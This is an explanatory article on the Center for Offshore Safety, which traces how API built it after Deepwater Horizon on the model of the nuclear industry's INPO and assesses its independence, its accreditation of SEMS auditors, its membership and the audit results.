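# The Center for Offshore Safety: how the oil industry copied the nuclear industry's safety institute after Deepwater Horizon

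## What the Commission asked for: an INPO for offshore oil, separate from the lobby

The Center for Offshore Safety (the Center, or COS) is a US industry body that promotes safety in offshore oil and gas drilling. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, created the Center within its own organisation in March 2011. API lobbies for the industry and writes technical standards. In January 2011, a presidential commission had urged oil companies to set up a safety institute and keep it apart from API. The commission's model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities founded in 1979 and fund so that they can inspect and grade one another's plants.

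On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. BP, the operator, was responsible for the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. At least 4.9 million barrels of oil had spilled by the time engineers permanently sealed the well in September, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

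In May 2010 President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (the Commission), led by former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly. In its January 2011 report, the Commission concluded that the mistakes of BP, Halliburton and Transocean cast doubt on "the safety culture of the entire industry". It did not blame BP alone, though the company's record would have made that easy. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005.

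The Commission argued in *Changing Business as Usual*, the eighth chapter of its report, that the contractors' failings could hardly be peculiar to BP, because Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs and Halliburton's companies had worked on most producing deepwater wells. It also counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, at dozens of companies. And from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers there died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same firms operated in both places. This comparison is weaker evidence about blowouts than it looks, because death rates also reflect everyday hazards, and the Commission itself faulted BP for watching injury rates while neglecting the risk of a major accident. API rejected the verdict on the industry. Its upstream director, Erik Milito, called it a disservice to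 the thousands of workers committed to safety, as Safety+Health reported in *Blame to go around*.

### How INPO worked

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The panel that President Carter appointed to investigate told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, while a federal regulator prescribed strict rules. The utilities founded INPO two months after that advice. By 2011 it had about 400 employees, a budget of roughly $100 million a year and a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. Its members were the 26 utilities that ran the country's 104 reactors, at 66 sites, and each paid according to the number of reactors it owned.

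INPO inspected every site once every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. A third were its own permanent inspectors, another third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. According to the Commission, each inspection took five to six weeks: two weeks studying data the site had sent ahead, two weeks at the plant, a week of review and writing, and perhaps another week going over the results with INPO's president. At the plant, the team examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and assessed how crews performed in simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes. Because so many inspectors worked at other plants, they also took better methods home.

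INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites held a 1, slightly more held a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent held a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference's guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units, and knew less about two of his coal-fired ones.

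Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage at their plants. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged well-graded sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere. None ever tried, and the Commission expected NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing cover from any that did.

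INPO kept its grades from the public. It posted useful lessons on a private website for the industry, with plant names removed. But it met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and notified the agency of serious problems at particular plants.

The industry learned how much influence INPO could have from the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly. INPO scheduled more inspections, called meetings and sent letters detailing its concerns. Those concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. By 1988 several top executives had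 lost their jobs.

The Commission saw Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power. The case shows INPO's dependence on the regulator just as well, since more than three years passed between the first reports and the departures, and the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant. INPO did sometimes succeed without such an order, persuading some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay starting them, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

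The industry's results improved a great deal over the same decades. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the Commission in August 2010 that a typical reactor's output had risen from 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 per cent, and that its automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every US nuclear utility belonged to it and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Commission wrote only that INPO "does appear to have helped". It also noted a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that a body funded by the industry might not be impartial.

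Utilities put up with such treatment from their peers because, after Three Mile Island, each knew that an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could finish the business for all of them. The industry came together, as Joseph Rees put it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The utilities also shared the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than its first layer of insurance covers. Damage to a member's own plant falls on the mutual insurer. The utilities were also pressed to join. Ellis's lecture slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), list an ultimatum that made membership mandatory and a single strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, among the reasons self-regulation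 worked.

### The argument for copying it, and the differences

The Commission never proposed that an institute should replace government. It believed that oil companies would not reduce risk enough without effective oversight. As a warning, it cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 had let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the crash of 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Commission also cited the electric utilities' voluntary plan for managing coal ash. The Environmental Protection Agency had stepped back from regulating the waste, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

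But the Commission also thought that government could not do the job alone, because it would never know as much as the companies. Federal salaries were too low to attract the engineers who understood deepwater drilling, and a thorough inspection needs them. INPO had avoided the same problem by matching industry pay and borrowing staff.

The oil companies also had a motive, in the Commission's view, because their reputation, and perhaps their survival, depended on the worst performer among them. The months after Macondo showed this, when a federal moratorium stopped all deepwater drilling in the Gulf, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP. The companies also had the money, as BP's spending on the spill showed. And the government had leverage over them that it lacked over the utilities, since it manages offshore oil on the public's behalf and could make membership of a safety institute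 a term of every lease.

The shared motive is the least secure of these premises because it fades. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the industry promised large sums for cleanup research, but the Commission found that the companies soon forgot the promise.

The Commission admitted that oil differed from nuclear power in ways that would force changes to the model:

- Offshore drilling involved many kinds of company, from global majors to small independents, where INPO had 26 utilities. The Commission's partial answer was that the utilities had been fragmented as well before Three Mile Island.
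- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the Commission that his industry kept moving to new locations and new technologies. There were also far more offshore installations than nuclear sites, so the Commission suggested starting with the riskiest, such as deepwater exploration rigs, which were about as numerous as nuclear sites.
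- Oil companies compete, and an inspector on loan from a rival might see trade secrets. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore regulator, raised this worry. The Commission replied that the institute would have to protect proprietary information, without explaining how.
- Executives would want assurance that joint work on safety could not later expose them to antitrust claims.

Ellis's slides give much the same list from INPO's side. Utilities were regional and competed less, their technology was "essentially identical", and they had no secrets to protect.

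NEIL also tied nuclear operators' insurance premiums to INPO's grades, and the Commission could point to no offshore insurer that did the same. It mentioned mutual insurance funds only as one proposal among several. The few largest oil companies could insure themselves anyway, so the firms with the most influence over an institute would be the least exposed to higher premiums.

### Conditions for a credible institute

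In its volume of recommendations and in the eighth chapter, the Commission set out what the new body would need:

- It must be separate from API and from any other trade or advocacy group, under a director whom both the companies and the public would trust.
- Chief executives of the leading companies must create it and fund it well, and their boards must back it. It should have both rewards and sanctions at its disposal.
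- Its own staff must carry out the audits, together with experts on secondment from the companies, and the audits must assess a company's safety culture in practice.
- It must share safety findings and best practices across the industry and analyse the combined data for trends. The Commission suggested that companies also report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.
- It must measure members against the best standards in the world and require them to bind their contractors to its rules.
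- An independent outsider must audit the institute itself after its first five years.
- A strong government regulator must work alongside it. The Commission wanted a new safety agency within the Department of the Interior, with fees from the industry to pay for it.

The Commission did not include compulsory membership among these demands. In December 2010, some commissioners had said that firms might need to be required to join before they could drill in risky areas, Insurance Journal (2010) reported. In its final text, the Commission deferred the question, saying that the regulator might make participation mandatory once the institute had shown that it improved safety. This cautious approach meant that the offshore institute would begin without the compulsion that Ellis thought had helped INPO.

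The Commission could not guarantee a strong regulator either, since that depended on Congress. Reilly had described INPO as a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute for" it. Yet in January 2011 he argued that the case for an industry institute would grow stronger if Congress failed to act, according to Facing South's *BP oil spill commission taking case for industry reform to Congress* (2011). His argument made political sense, but by the Commission's reasoning, an institute was most likely to fail alongside a weak regulator.

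### The case against API

API was the obvious home for a safety institute because it had decades of technical expertise and the Interior Department had long adopted its standards as federal regulations. The Commission did not dispute that expertise, and it named API's Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), a 1993 standard for managing offshore hazards, as a reasonable starting point for the new institute's rules.

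The Commission objected to API's other role as the industry's principal lobbyist. API regularly fought rules that the regulator thought would make drilling safer, because they would also make it more expensive. The Commission held that this role had damaged API's standards. One industry representative told it that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The government copied API's standards into its regulations, so federal regulations had the same weakness. When Macondo blew out, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or on the pressure test that should have revealed the leak.

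The remark about the lowest common denominator comes from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence by itself. API's record on safety management systems is better documented. A Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) is an operator's documented system for managing hazards, and every operator in US federal waters must now have one. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, introduced the idea in July 1991 under a slightly different name. Operators asked to develop it themselves and adopt it voluntarily. API published RP 75 in May 1993, and MMS then promised two years without new rules. In 1996, MMS announced in *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* that it was still collecting information before deciding whether to continue the voluntary approach.

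From the early 2000s, MMS tried to make such systems compulsory, but API "steadfastly resisted", in the Commission's words. The government announced a mandatory rule only in September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. Many companies in the Gulf already worked under such systems in the North Sea.

API was not solely to blame for the delay, because MMS chose to offer the moratorium. One MMS official said the agency wanted to act "more as a partner than a policeman", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government New slant on safety*. The history does not prove that an earlier rule would have prevented Macondo, but it does support the narrower point the Commission needed, that API had worked against a safety measure when it threatened to impose new obligations on its members.

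The Commission also objected to how API makes decisions. It called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because API works by consensus, which gives reluctant companies a say in how demanding a standard will be. Moving the institute out of API would not remove that difficulty, since oil executives would still sit on its board, as utility executives sit on INPO's. The nuclear industry had left policy to a separate organisation in Washington, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and Ellis told the Commission that INPO "specifically, legally and philosophically" could not act as an advocate.

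The Commission's staff said publicly in December 2010 that a lobbying group such as API should not run the institute. When the final report appeared the following month, API was already developing its own deepwater safety programme, Safety+Health reported.

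## What the industry built: a center inside API that accredits auditors

API replied to the Commission on 11 January 2011, saying that the industry had already taken significant action in line with the Commission's recommendations. Erik Milito accused the Commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". That was not quite fair, since the Commission had also examined the wider industry's record. API's statement, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), cited more than 235 API standards for exploration and production, 80 of which were referred to in government regulations. API welcomed the proposal to give the federal inspection agency more money and hoped for quicker approval of new wells, but did not mention a safety institute.

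API resisted compulsory SEMS between 2006 and 2009. It argued that offshore companies had an admirable safety record, that a voluntary programme could suit each company's culture, and that a detailed written plan would not ensure better performance (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023, *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*).

On 17 March 2011 API's board endorsed creating the Center. It would be based in Houston and open to any company exploring or producing in deep water, Snow reported in *API board approve industry offshore safety center*. API's president, Jack Gerard, said in a statement carried by ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety* that it would rely on "independent, third-party auditing and verification". API's standards and certification arm, which has separate funding, would run it, according to Fox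 News' *API to establish offshore safety center in Houston*. This separated the Center somewhat from API's lobbyists, but it was still part of API.

One outside observer, the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, called the decision encouraging in *API to Establish Offshore Safety Center* (2011). It liked the link to API's standards work but warned that the organisational details would be critical. The federal SEMS rules are based on RP 75, which API writes, so a body that helps companies apply the standard benefits from being close to the people who draft it.

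The *Testimony of Russell Holmes* (2021) to the Senate energy committee gives the Center's own account of its purpose. Holmes, the Center's director, had joined the year before after 27 years in the Coast Guard, most recently as its lead regulator for offshore oil and gas. He said that major accidents happen when the barriers against them have weaknesses, and that a company with a good SEMS finds and corrects those weaknesses. Uniform audits, he said, make it easier for companies to learn from one another's results. Holmes traced the Center's origin to the recommendations of the Commission and of industry study teams, but did not mention that the Commission had wanted the new body outside API.

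### Who runs the Center

The Center is a unit of Global Industry Services, the API division that handles standards, certification, training and safety programmes. Its governing board has up to 24 members, representing oil and gas producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations. API approves the board's members, the Center's charter and its annual plans, and reviews what the Center produces for member companies, the industry or the public. According to Delimatsis and colleagues, the Center also answers to several API committees and must follow API's internal policies. They suggested giving offshore workers seats on the board. API's *Following Through* (2020) describes the board as diverse, meaning that it includes operators, drilling contractors and suppliers.

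By early 2012 the board had 22 members. According to Platts' *U.S. Offshore Oil Safety Center Aims to Certify Drilling Contractors* (2012), they included Transocean and Halliburton, two of the three companies whose mistakes the Commission had blamed for the blowout. Charlie Williams, then the chairman, said the Center was working to extend its audits from operators to drilling contractors. This would have partly met the Commission's demand that members bind their contractors to the institute's rules. But federal rules still put the duty on the operator, which must check a contractor's safety record before hiring it and verify that its crews follow the operator's SEMS.

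In March 2012 the board made Williams the Center's first executive director. API announced in *Center for Offshore Safety names Charlie Williams, Executive Director* (2012) that his top priority was to help operators "perform at their very best" in putting SEMS into practice.

In 2015 the Center opened its membership to companies working at any depth in US federal waters. API members that operate offshore must join, and membership is voluntary for everyone else.

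### How the Center gained a legal role

The first SEMS rule appeared on 15 October 2010 and was due to take effect a month later. It made RP 75 compulsory for every operator in federal waters, as Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems* reported. Operators also had to audit their systems but could use their own staff. The results were of little use to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore safety regulator from 2011 until its merger into the Marine Minerals Administration in 2026. Auditors used different methods and report formats and looked at different activities, so BSEE could not tell how well many of the systems were working.

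The Center had already begun to accredit audit firms in 2012 and had published standards for conducting audits and for the skills auditors needed. In 2013 BSEE issued a second rule, known as SEMS II, which required every operator to use an outside audit firm, or audit service provider. The rule made three of the Center's documents part of federal regulations. They cover auditors' qualifications, the conduct of audits, and the accreditation of audit firms. SEMS II also required a BSEE-approved accreditation body to decide which firms could do the audits.

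Since June 2015, BSEE has required every operator, whether or not it belongs to the Center, to use an auditor that the Center has accredited. By March 2021 there were five such firms.

The Center therefore helped write the requirements it had to meet. To win approval, an accreditation body must meet an international standard for such bodies, and its accreditation process must be equivalent to, or at least as demanding as, the one in the Center's own document. Other organisations can legally apply. Under the current rules, published in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the government's online edition of its regulations, operators must read "accreditation body" wherever the three documents mention the Center, and they do not have to join it. The Center was still the only accreditation body when Delimatsis and colleagues published their study in 2023, and BSEE does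 not appear to have approved a second one since.

BSEE may audit the Center and impose new requirements on it, and the two have a memorandum of understanding about the Center's role. The rules contain no penalties for an accreditation body that does its job badly.

Delimatsis and colleagues call this arrangement co-regulation, meaning that government requires a result and leaves part of the rule-writing or checking to industry. Here industry does part of both, since API's RP 75 supplies most of what a SEMS must contain and firms accredited by the Center check whether operators comply.

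BSEE did not explain why it chose outside auditors over its own inspectors. Delimatsis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. BSEE may have lacked the staff, money and expertise, or it may not have wanted companies to rely on the government to manage their safety. Some evidence supports the first reason. When the government asked in 2006 who should verify SEMS plans, most of those who replied favoured a third party, because the regulator might be unable to handle at least one plan for every operator. Many of them had an interest in the answer. To address the same shortage, the Commission proposed an institute whose own staff would carry out the audits.

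### One operator's three years

A small operator with four platforms in the Gulf of Mexico might, for example, put its SEMS into effect on 1 January 2027. Under the rules as they stood in August 2026, the system must cover 17 elements. Thirteen come from RP 75, including hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, emergency response, the condition of critical equipment, and "management of change", which requires the operator to review any change to equipment, procedures or personnel before making it.

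BSEE added the other four elements in 2013:

- Everyone on board must have the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.
- One identified person must have the final say over work on the platform at any time.
- Managers must consult employees when they develop or change the SEMS.
- Everyone must have a way to report unsafe conditions.

The first audit must start within two years. The operator hires one of the accredited firms and chooses 1 October 2028 as the start date. At least 30 days earlier, it sends BSEE a plan giving the firm's qualifications and the platforms the firm will visit, say two of the four. BSEE can change the list, for example by adding a platform that has had more accidents. The audit team's leader must come from the audit firm and have no affiliation with the operator, but the operator's employees may fill other places on the team.

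The team checks all 17 elements. It finds that the crew on one platform is behind on testing gas detectors and that some contractors lack the required training. It finishes on 15 November. The operator then has 60 days, until 14 January 2029, to send BSEE the audit report and a corrective action plan, which must name the people responsible for fixing each problem. BSEE can object if the schedule is too slow or the remedies are inadequate. It may also check later that the operator has made the corrections and that they work.

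Over the next two years, the operator's managers must review the SEMS at least annually, and the company must send BSEE its safety performance data by 31 March each year. BSEE may visit at random or because of the operator's record. If there is a serious fire in 2030, BSEE can order an extra audit at the operator's expense or conduct one itself, and in either case the operator must submit another corrective action plan. For breaches of the SEMS rules, BSEE can issue a formal notice, impose a fine or start proceedings to disqualify the company as an operator. In November 2013, after the first round of audits, BSEE ordered five operators to halt operations because they had not submitted their audit plans and audits.

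The next regular audit must begin by 1 October 2031, three years after the start of the first. BSEE also groups audits into industry-wide rounds, but newer companies can have had fewer audits than there have been rounds. BSEE (2024) noted that not all operators that had begun work after 2014 were on their fourth audit in the fourth round.

The Center decides which firms may audit the imaginary operator and wrote the standards they follow, which can make audits more consistent. Unlike INPO, it does not inspect or grade operators itself. The operator's report goes to BSEE, and the process does not require the company's executives to explain a poor result to their rivals. The Center can withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, but it has no comparable power over an operator that gets a bad audit.

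### Incident data, guides and certificates

The Center comes closer to the Commission's plan in sharing lessons. Members send it reports of incidents and near misses, figures on their safety performance and the results of their SEMS audits. It publishes an analysis every year and writes up some incidents as one-page "Safety Shares", which offshore crews can discuss before similar work. Members choose what incident data to supply, and they supply it under confidentiality agreements. For the Center's 2019 report, BSEE also supplied audit results from companies outside the membership, with the operators' names removed.

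The Center's committees use the data to identify common weaknesses and write guides to good practice, which anyone can download for free. Holmes's examples included guides on executives' visits to offshore sites, safety culture, writing procedures and how a company can assess the maturity of its own SEMS.

The Center also awards SEMS certificates. To earn one, a company must have a system that meets RP 75, be audited by an accredited firm and complete any corrective action. In July 2023 the Center extended the scheme to offshore wind and to operations outside US waters, according to API's *Center for Offshore Safety now offering SEMS Certificates for Offshore Wind* (2023). A certificate is the closest thing the Center has to a grade, but it doesn't show how far a company exceeds the standard.

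These certificates can follow the fourth edition of RP 75, which API published in 2019, although federal rules still require the third edition, from 2004. The fourth edition recommends that companies design controls around the risks of each operation and relies less on prescribed steps, so auditors need a different approach. The Center has written an audit guide for it and developed a three-part training course, whose last part, on-site auditing practice, was due to start in 2026, according to Maritime Magazines' *New RP 75 Training Supports a Safer Offshore Future*.

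A new edition of an industry standard has no legal force until the government adopts it in a rule. In June 2026 BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated 40 of the standards in the agency's regulations and added 23 others, but RP 75 was not among them. The rule replaced the 2004 edition of the international standard for accreditation bodies with the 2017 edition, but in mid-August the section that applies this standard to the Center still cited the 2004 edition.

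BSEE has planned a separate rule, SEMS III, to adopt the fourth edition of RP 75. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda*, which dates from July 2025 or later, listed the rule at the proposal stage and said it would also change the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems. On 8 September 2026, the rule was not among the Interior Department drafts in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), which lists regulations awaiting White House review.

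## Is the Center independent enough, and has it made drilling safer?

### Independence from API

Five years after API created the Center, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, renewed the Commission's call for a separate body. Its May 2016 report, *Beyond Compliance*, called the Center "a strong, positive step" but recommended an independent organisation with "no advocacy role". The committee thought the public saw API's main job as promoting its members' interests, not finding their weaknesses, and would therefore doubt the Center's objectivity. This concern would apply even if API had never interfered in the Center's work.

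A later National Academies committee was less critical. In *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), it agreed that the Center was "not fully independent of API", but noted that the Center belongs to API's technical side, which writes standards and is organised separately from the lobbyists. It added that using API's existing administration had saved the Center money that it could spend on safety.

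This reply is more convincing about cost than about independence, since API still approves the Center's board and reviews its publications. API's influence over offshore regulation does not prove bias, but Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that this influence grew after the disaster because API now helps supervise the rules as well as write them.

The 2023 committee also found that, unlike INPO, the Center does not bring top executives together to lead other companies or put pressure on them. Leaving API would not fix that by itself. The committee suspected that fear of lawsuits was keeping oil companies from being as open as the nuclear and aviation industries.

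### Auditors and the operators who hire them

Each operator chooses its own audit firm. Delimatsis and colleagues object that the SEMS rules do not require these firms to be independent of the operators they audit. By contrast, an accreditation body must have procedures to avoid conflicts of interest with the firms it accredits.

The wording of the rule only partly supports this objection. In August 2026 the eCFR text defined an audit service provider as an "independent third-party organization" and required an unaffiliated team leader, but it did not define independence or require the rest of the team to be unaffiliated. It also did not bar an operator from rehiring the same firm indefinitely or buying other services from it. Any such limits would have to come from the Center's standards, which the rule incorporates, and the firms still have a commercial reason to keep their clients happy.

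In 2012 another National Academies committee had preferred audits by trained company employees who did not work at the facility under audit, because it thought a company would be more likely to act on findings it regarded as its own. BSEE chose outside firms instead. The National Academies suggested in 2023 that this was presumably because the public would trust outside firms more.

BSEE's review of 50 audit reports, published in February 2024, gives some idea of how the audit firms behave. It found that some auditors repeated very similar praise in many of their reports. Auditors complimented operators' leadership on its commitment and openness 25 times, under two different headings. But they also recorded several deficiencies in a typical audit, so they were not approving everything they saw. BSEE did not compare the auditors' findings with those of government inspectors on the same platforms,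 which would be a better test.

### Who takes part

In March 2021 the Center had 18 members: 11 operators, three drilling contractors and four service companies. About 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors were working in US federal waters, according to Delimatsis and colleagues, so fewer than one in five of each group had joined.

They write that membership had fallen from 20 in 2016 to 18 in 2021, but the real fall was probably larger. In May 2016 the National Academies counted 30 members: 14 operators, six drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies. The figure of 20 matches the operators and drilling contractors alone, but the 18 members in 2021 included service companies.

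The Center looks much bigger when measured by activity. The National Academies reported in 2023 that its members accounted for about 60 per cent of offshore production. The Center put their share of activity in 2024 at 78 per cent, which Bud's Offshore Energy found consistent with BSEE's figures for hours worked.

Both kinds of figure can be true because a few companies produce most of the oil. In 2022 deepwater platforms supplied over 90 per cent of the oil and other liquids from federal waters and over 75 per cent of the gas, yet BSEE counted only 15 deepwater operators and about 75 deepwater platforms. A dozen large members can therefore account for most of the production while dozens of small companies stay outside. The rise from 60 to 78 per cent does not show growth, because one figure measures production and the other measures hours worked.

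The share of production is a better guide than the number of companies to the risk of another Macondo, because old shallow-water wells have low pressures and are unlikely to cause a national disaster. The number of companies matters more for everyday accidents and for the industry's reputation, which depends on its worst performer. In the audits from 2017 to 2020, shallow-water operators averaged 11 deficiencies each, compared with five for deepwater operators.

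According to Bud's Offshore Energy, the companies that were not members of the Center included LLOG, one of the 15 deepwater operators, and Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024. Only two drilling contractors, Helmerich & Payne and Valaris, were members. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon and had a seat on the Center's board in 2012, was not a member.

The lack of contractors is a particular weakness because they work 80 to 85 per cent of the hours offshore, and a voluntary body could have reached companies over which BSEE has little direct power. In 2016 a federal court in Louisiana held that BSEE could not fine contractors that were neither leaseholders nor operators.

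Charlie Williams, then the Center's director, answered the 2016 criticism by saying that non-members could use its work too. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," he told Oil & Gas Journal (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). That is a fair defence of the free guides, but a company that only downloads them does not share its own incidents or audit results.

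The 2016 committee suggested that the membership fee and the duty to share audit data might be discouraging companies from joining. The Center has since cut the fee to a nominal amount, and several smaller companies have joined. The committee also wanted membership to count towards a company's fitness to operate offshore, but left open whether the regulator or the industry should impose this. In 2023 companies could still operate offshore without joining.

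### Four rounds of audits

SEMS audits give the most systematic picture of how well operators manage hazards, and BSEE has reviewed four rounds of them. A "deficiency" in the table below is either a breach of a SEMS requirement or a weakness that could lead to one. The last column gives the share of deficiencies in five of the 17 SEMS elements: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures, safe work practices and the condition of critical equipment.

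| Round | Audit reports | Deficiencies per audit | Share in the same five elements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 to mid-2014 | 87 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2014 to mid-2017 | 60 | 9.4 | 49% |
| 2017 to mid-2020 | 52 | 9.2 | 62% |
| 2020 to early 2023 | 50 | 7.8 | 63% |

In the second round, 47 per cent of the auditors' findings were deficiencies, 28 per cent were opportunities for improvement and 25 per cent were good practices. Delimatsis and colleagues report that BSEE credited the Center's accreditation programme with making the audits more consistent, which allowed the agency to examine the results in more depth. This is the clearest evidence that the Center has achieved something, but it concerns the quality of audits rather than the safety of drilling.

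By the third round, every operator under review had a SEMS. Half the deficiencies arose because companies were not following their own policies and procedures. The review, which BSEE posted online in October 2020 without an author or date, also criticised auditors for working through a checklist of the 17 elements. It recommended paying more attention to performance and using records of past incidents to plan audits. INPO had avoided checklists for much the same reason.

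Most deficiencies in the fourth round were in the same five elements, which BSEE called a sign of "stalled progress". The rising percentages in the table overstate the problem, because deficiencies in the other 12 elements fell from 4.8 per audit in the second round to 2.9 in the fourth, leaving the five with a larger share of a smaller total. But the five did not improve. They had 4.7 deficiencies per audit in the second round, 5.7 in the third and 4.9 in the fourth.

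In 2009, before Macondo, the regulator proposed making only four elements of the system compulsory because its analysis had linked offshore incidents to them. All four are among the five that operators still struggle with.

Even the fall in the overall average is doubtful. Another table in BSEE's report gives fourth-round averages of 9.5 deficiencies for deepwater operators and 11.5 for shallow-water operators, both higher than in the third round. The overall average cannot be 7.8, which is lower than both, if the figures count the same things. In any case, a count can be high because the operator is poor or because the auditor was thorough.

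The audits also missed many drilling rigs, the kind of facility on which the 2010 disaster happened. Of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, 24 had never been included in a SEMS audit, and only 13 had been included in the latest round. By contrast, auditors had visited about 84 per cent of production facilities in water deeper than 200 metres.

Rigs often work under short contracts and then leave US waters. Operators may argue that a newly arrived rig has too few records to audit, or that auditing one about to leave is pointless. BSEE thought its regulations might not allow it to insist on an audit.

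Operators' responses to the audits were often superficial. One operator emailed its incident investigators to remind them to include corrective actions in their reports. Another removed lifting slings with unreadable identification tags. Steps like these address the immediate problem without identifying its cause or preventing it from happening again elsewhere. In three of the 50 audit reports, auditors noted that the operator had not corrected problems found in earlier audits.

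### Deaths, and what caused the changes

The Center's safety figures cover only part of the industry. Bud's Offshore Energy compared them with BSEE's records and found that the Center had counted three of the 12 occupational deaths in US federal waters from 2020 to 2024.

Most of the gap comes from the Center's limited membership. Five of the nine missing deaths occurred in 2022 at facilities run by non-members, four of them in a helicopter crash on a platform's landing deck. A sixth occurred at Fieldwood, which the blog also lists as a non-participant. But the Center also reported no deaths for 2024, when a worker died during an operation for a member. This omission is more serious because the Center's figures are supposed to cover its members' operations.

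Twelve deaths are too few to show reliably whether members are safer, and the single helicopter crash accounts for a third of them. Death rates are also a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. The blog credits the Center with strengthening companies' SEMS and influencing safety culture, but argues that an independent body should collect the data and that every operator should have to report.

BSEE funds another voluntary reporting programme, SafeOCS. It received data from companies representing 92 per cent of production in July 2022, but most operators and contractors did not take part in it either. In 2023 the National Academies concluded that neither SafeOCS nor the Center had enough years of data to show a trend. BSEE's own incident figures were generally low and improving, but the Academies' committee thought these figures could not show how the risk of a major accident had changed.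 In 2024 BSEE reported that some of its safety and environmental measures had levelled off and occasionally got worse.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to the Center, because so much else changed at the same time:

- The government made SEMS compulsory and tightened its rules on well design and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. It later relaxed some of the new requirements.
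- BSEE began to direct some inspections towards the riskiest operators and facilities.
- API issued or updated more than 250 safety standards, and the industry set up two organisations that can cap a runaway well.
- Companies removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms, mostly for economic reasons. This reduced the number of places where injuries and small spills could occur.

The 2023 committee judged that the reforms, including the creation of the Center, had together reduced risk. It did not estimate the Center's share.

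There is also no good comparison group. Every operator must use an auditor accredited by the Center, so the Center influences non-members too. Members tend to be larger companies, which might have had better safety systems anyway. And major blowouts are so rare that several years without one is little evidence that drilling has become safer.

### The regulator behind the Center

In its 2016 final report on Macondo, the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, warned that the arrangement could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" unless BSEE itself checked the quality and effectiveness of the audits. Delimatsis and colleagues quote this warning and also cite the board's concern that a regulator that does not carry out audits misses the chance to develop its own expertise.

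BSEE published little in the years that followed. It did not put its analyses of the second and third rounds online until 2020, and by the time Delimatsis and colleagues wrote, it had issued no annual reports since 2017. Its public list of violations does not give the reason for each one, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has punished an operator for a poor SEMS. The detailed review of the fourth round was a clear improvement.

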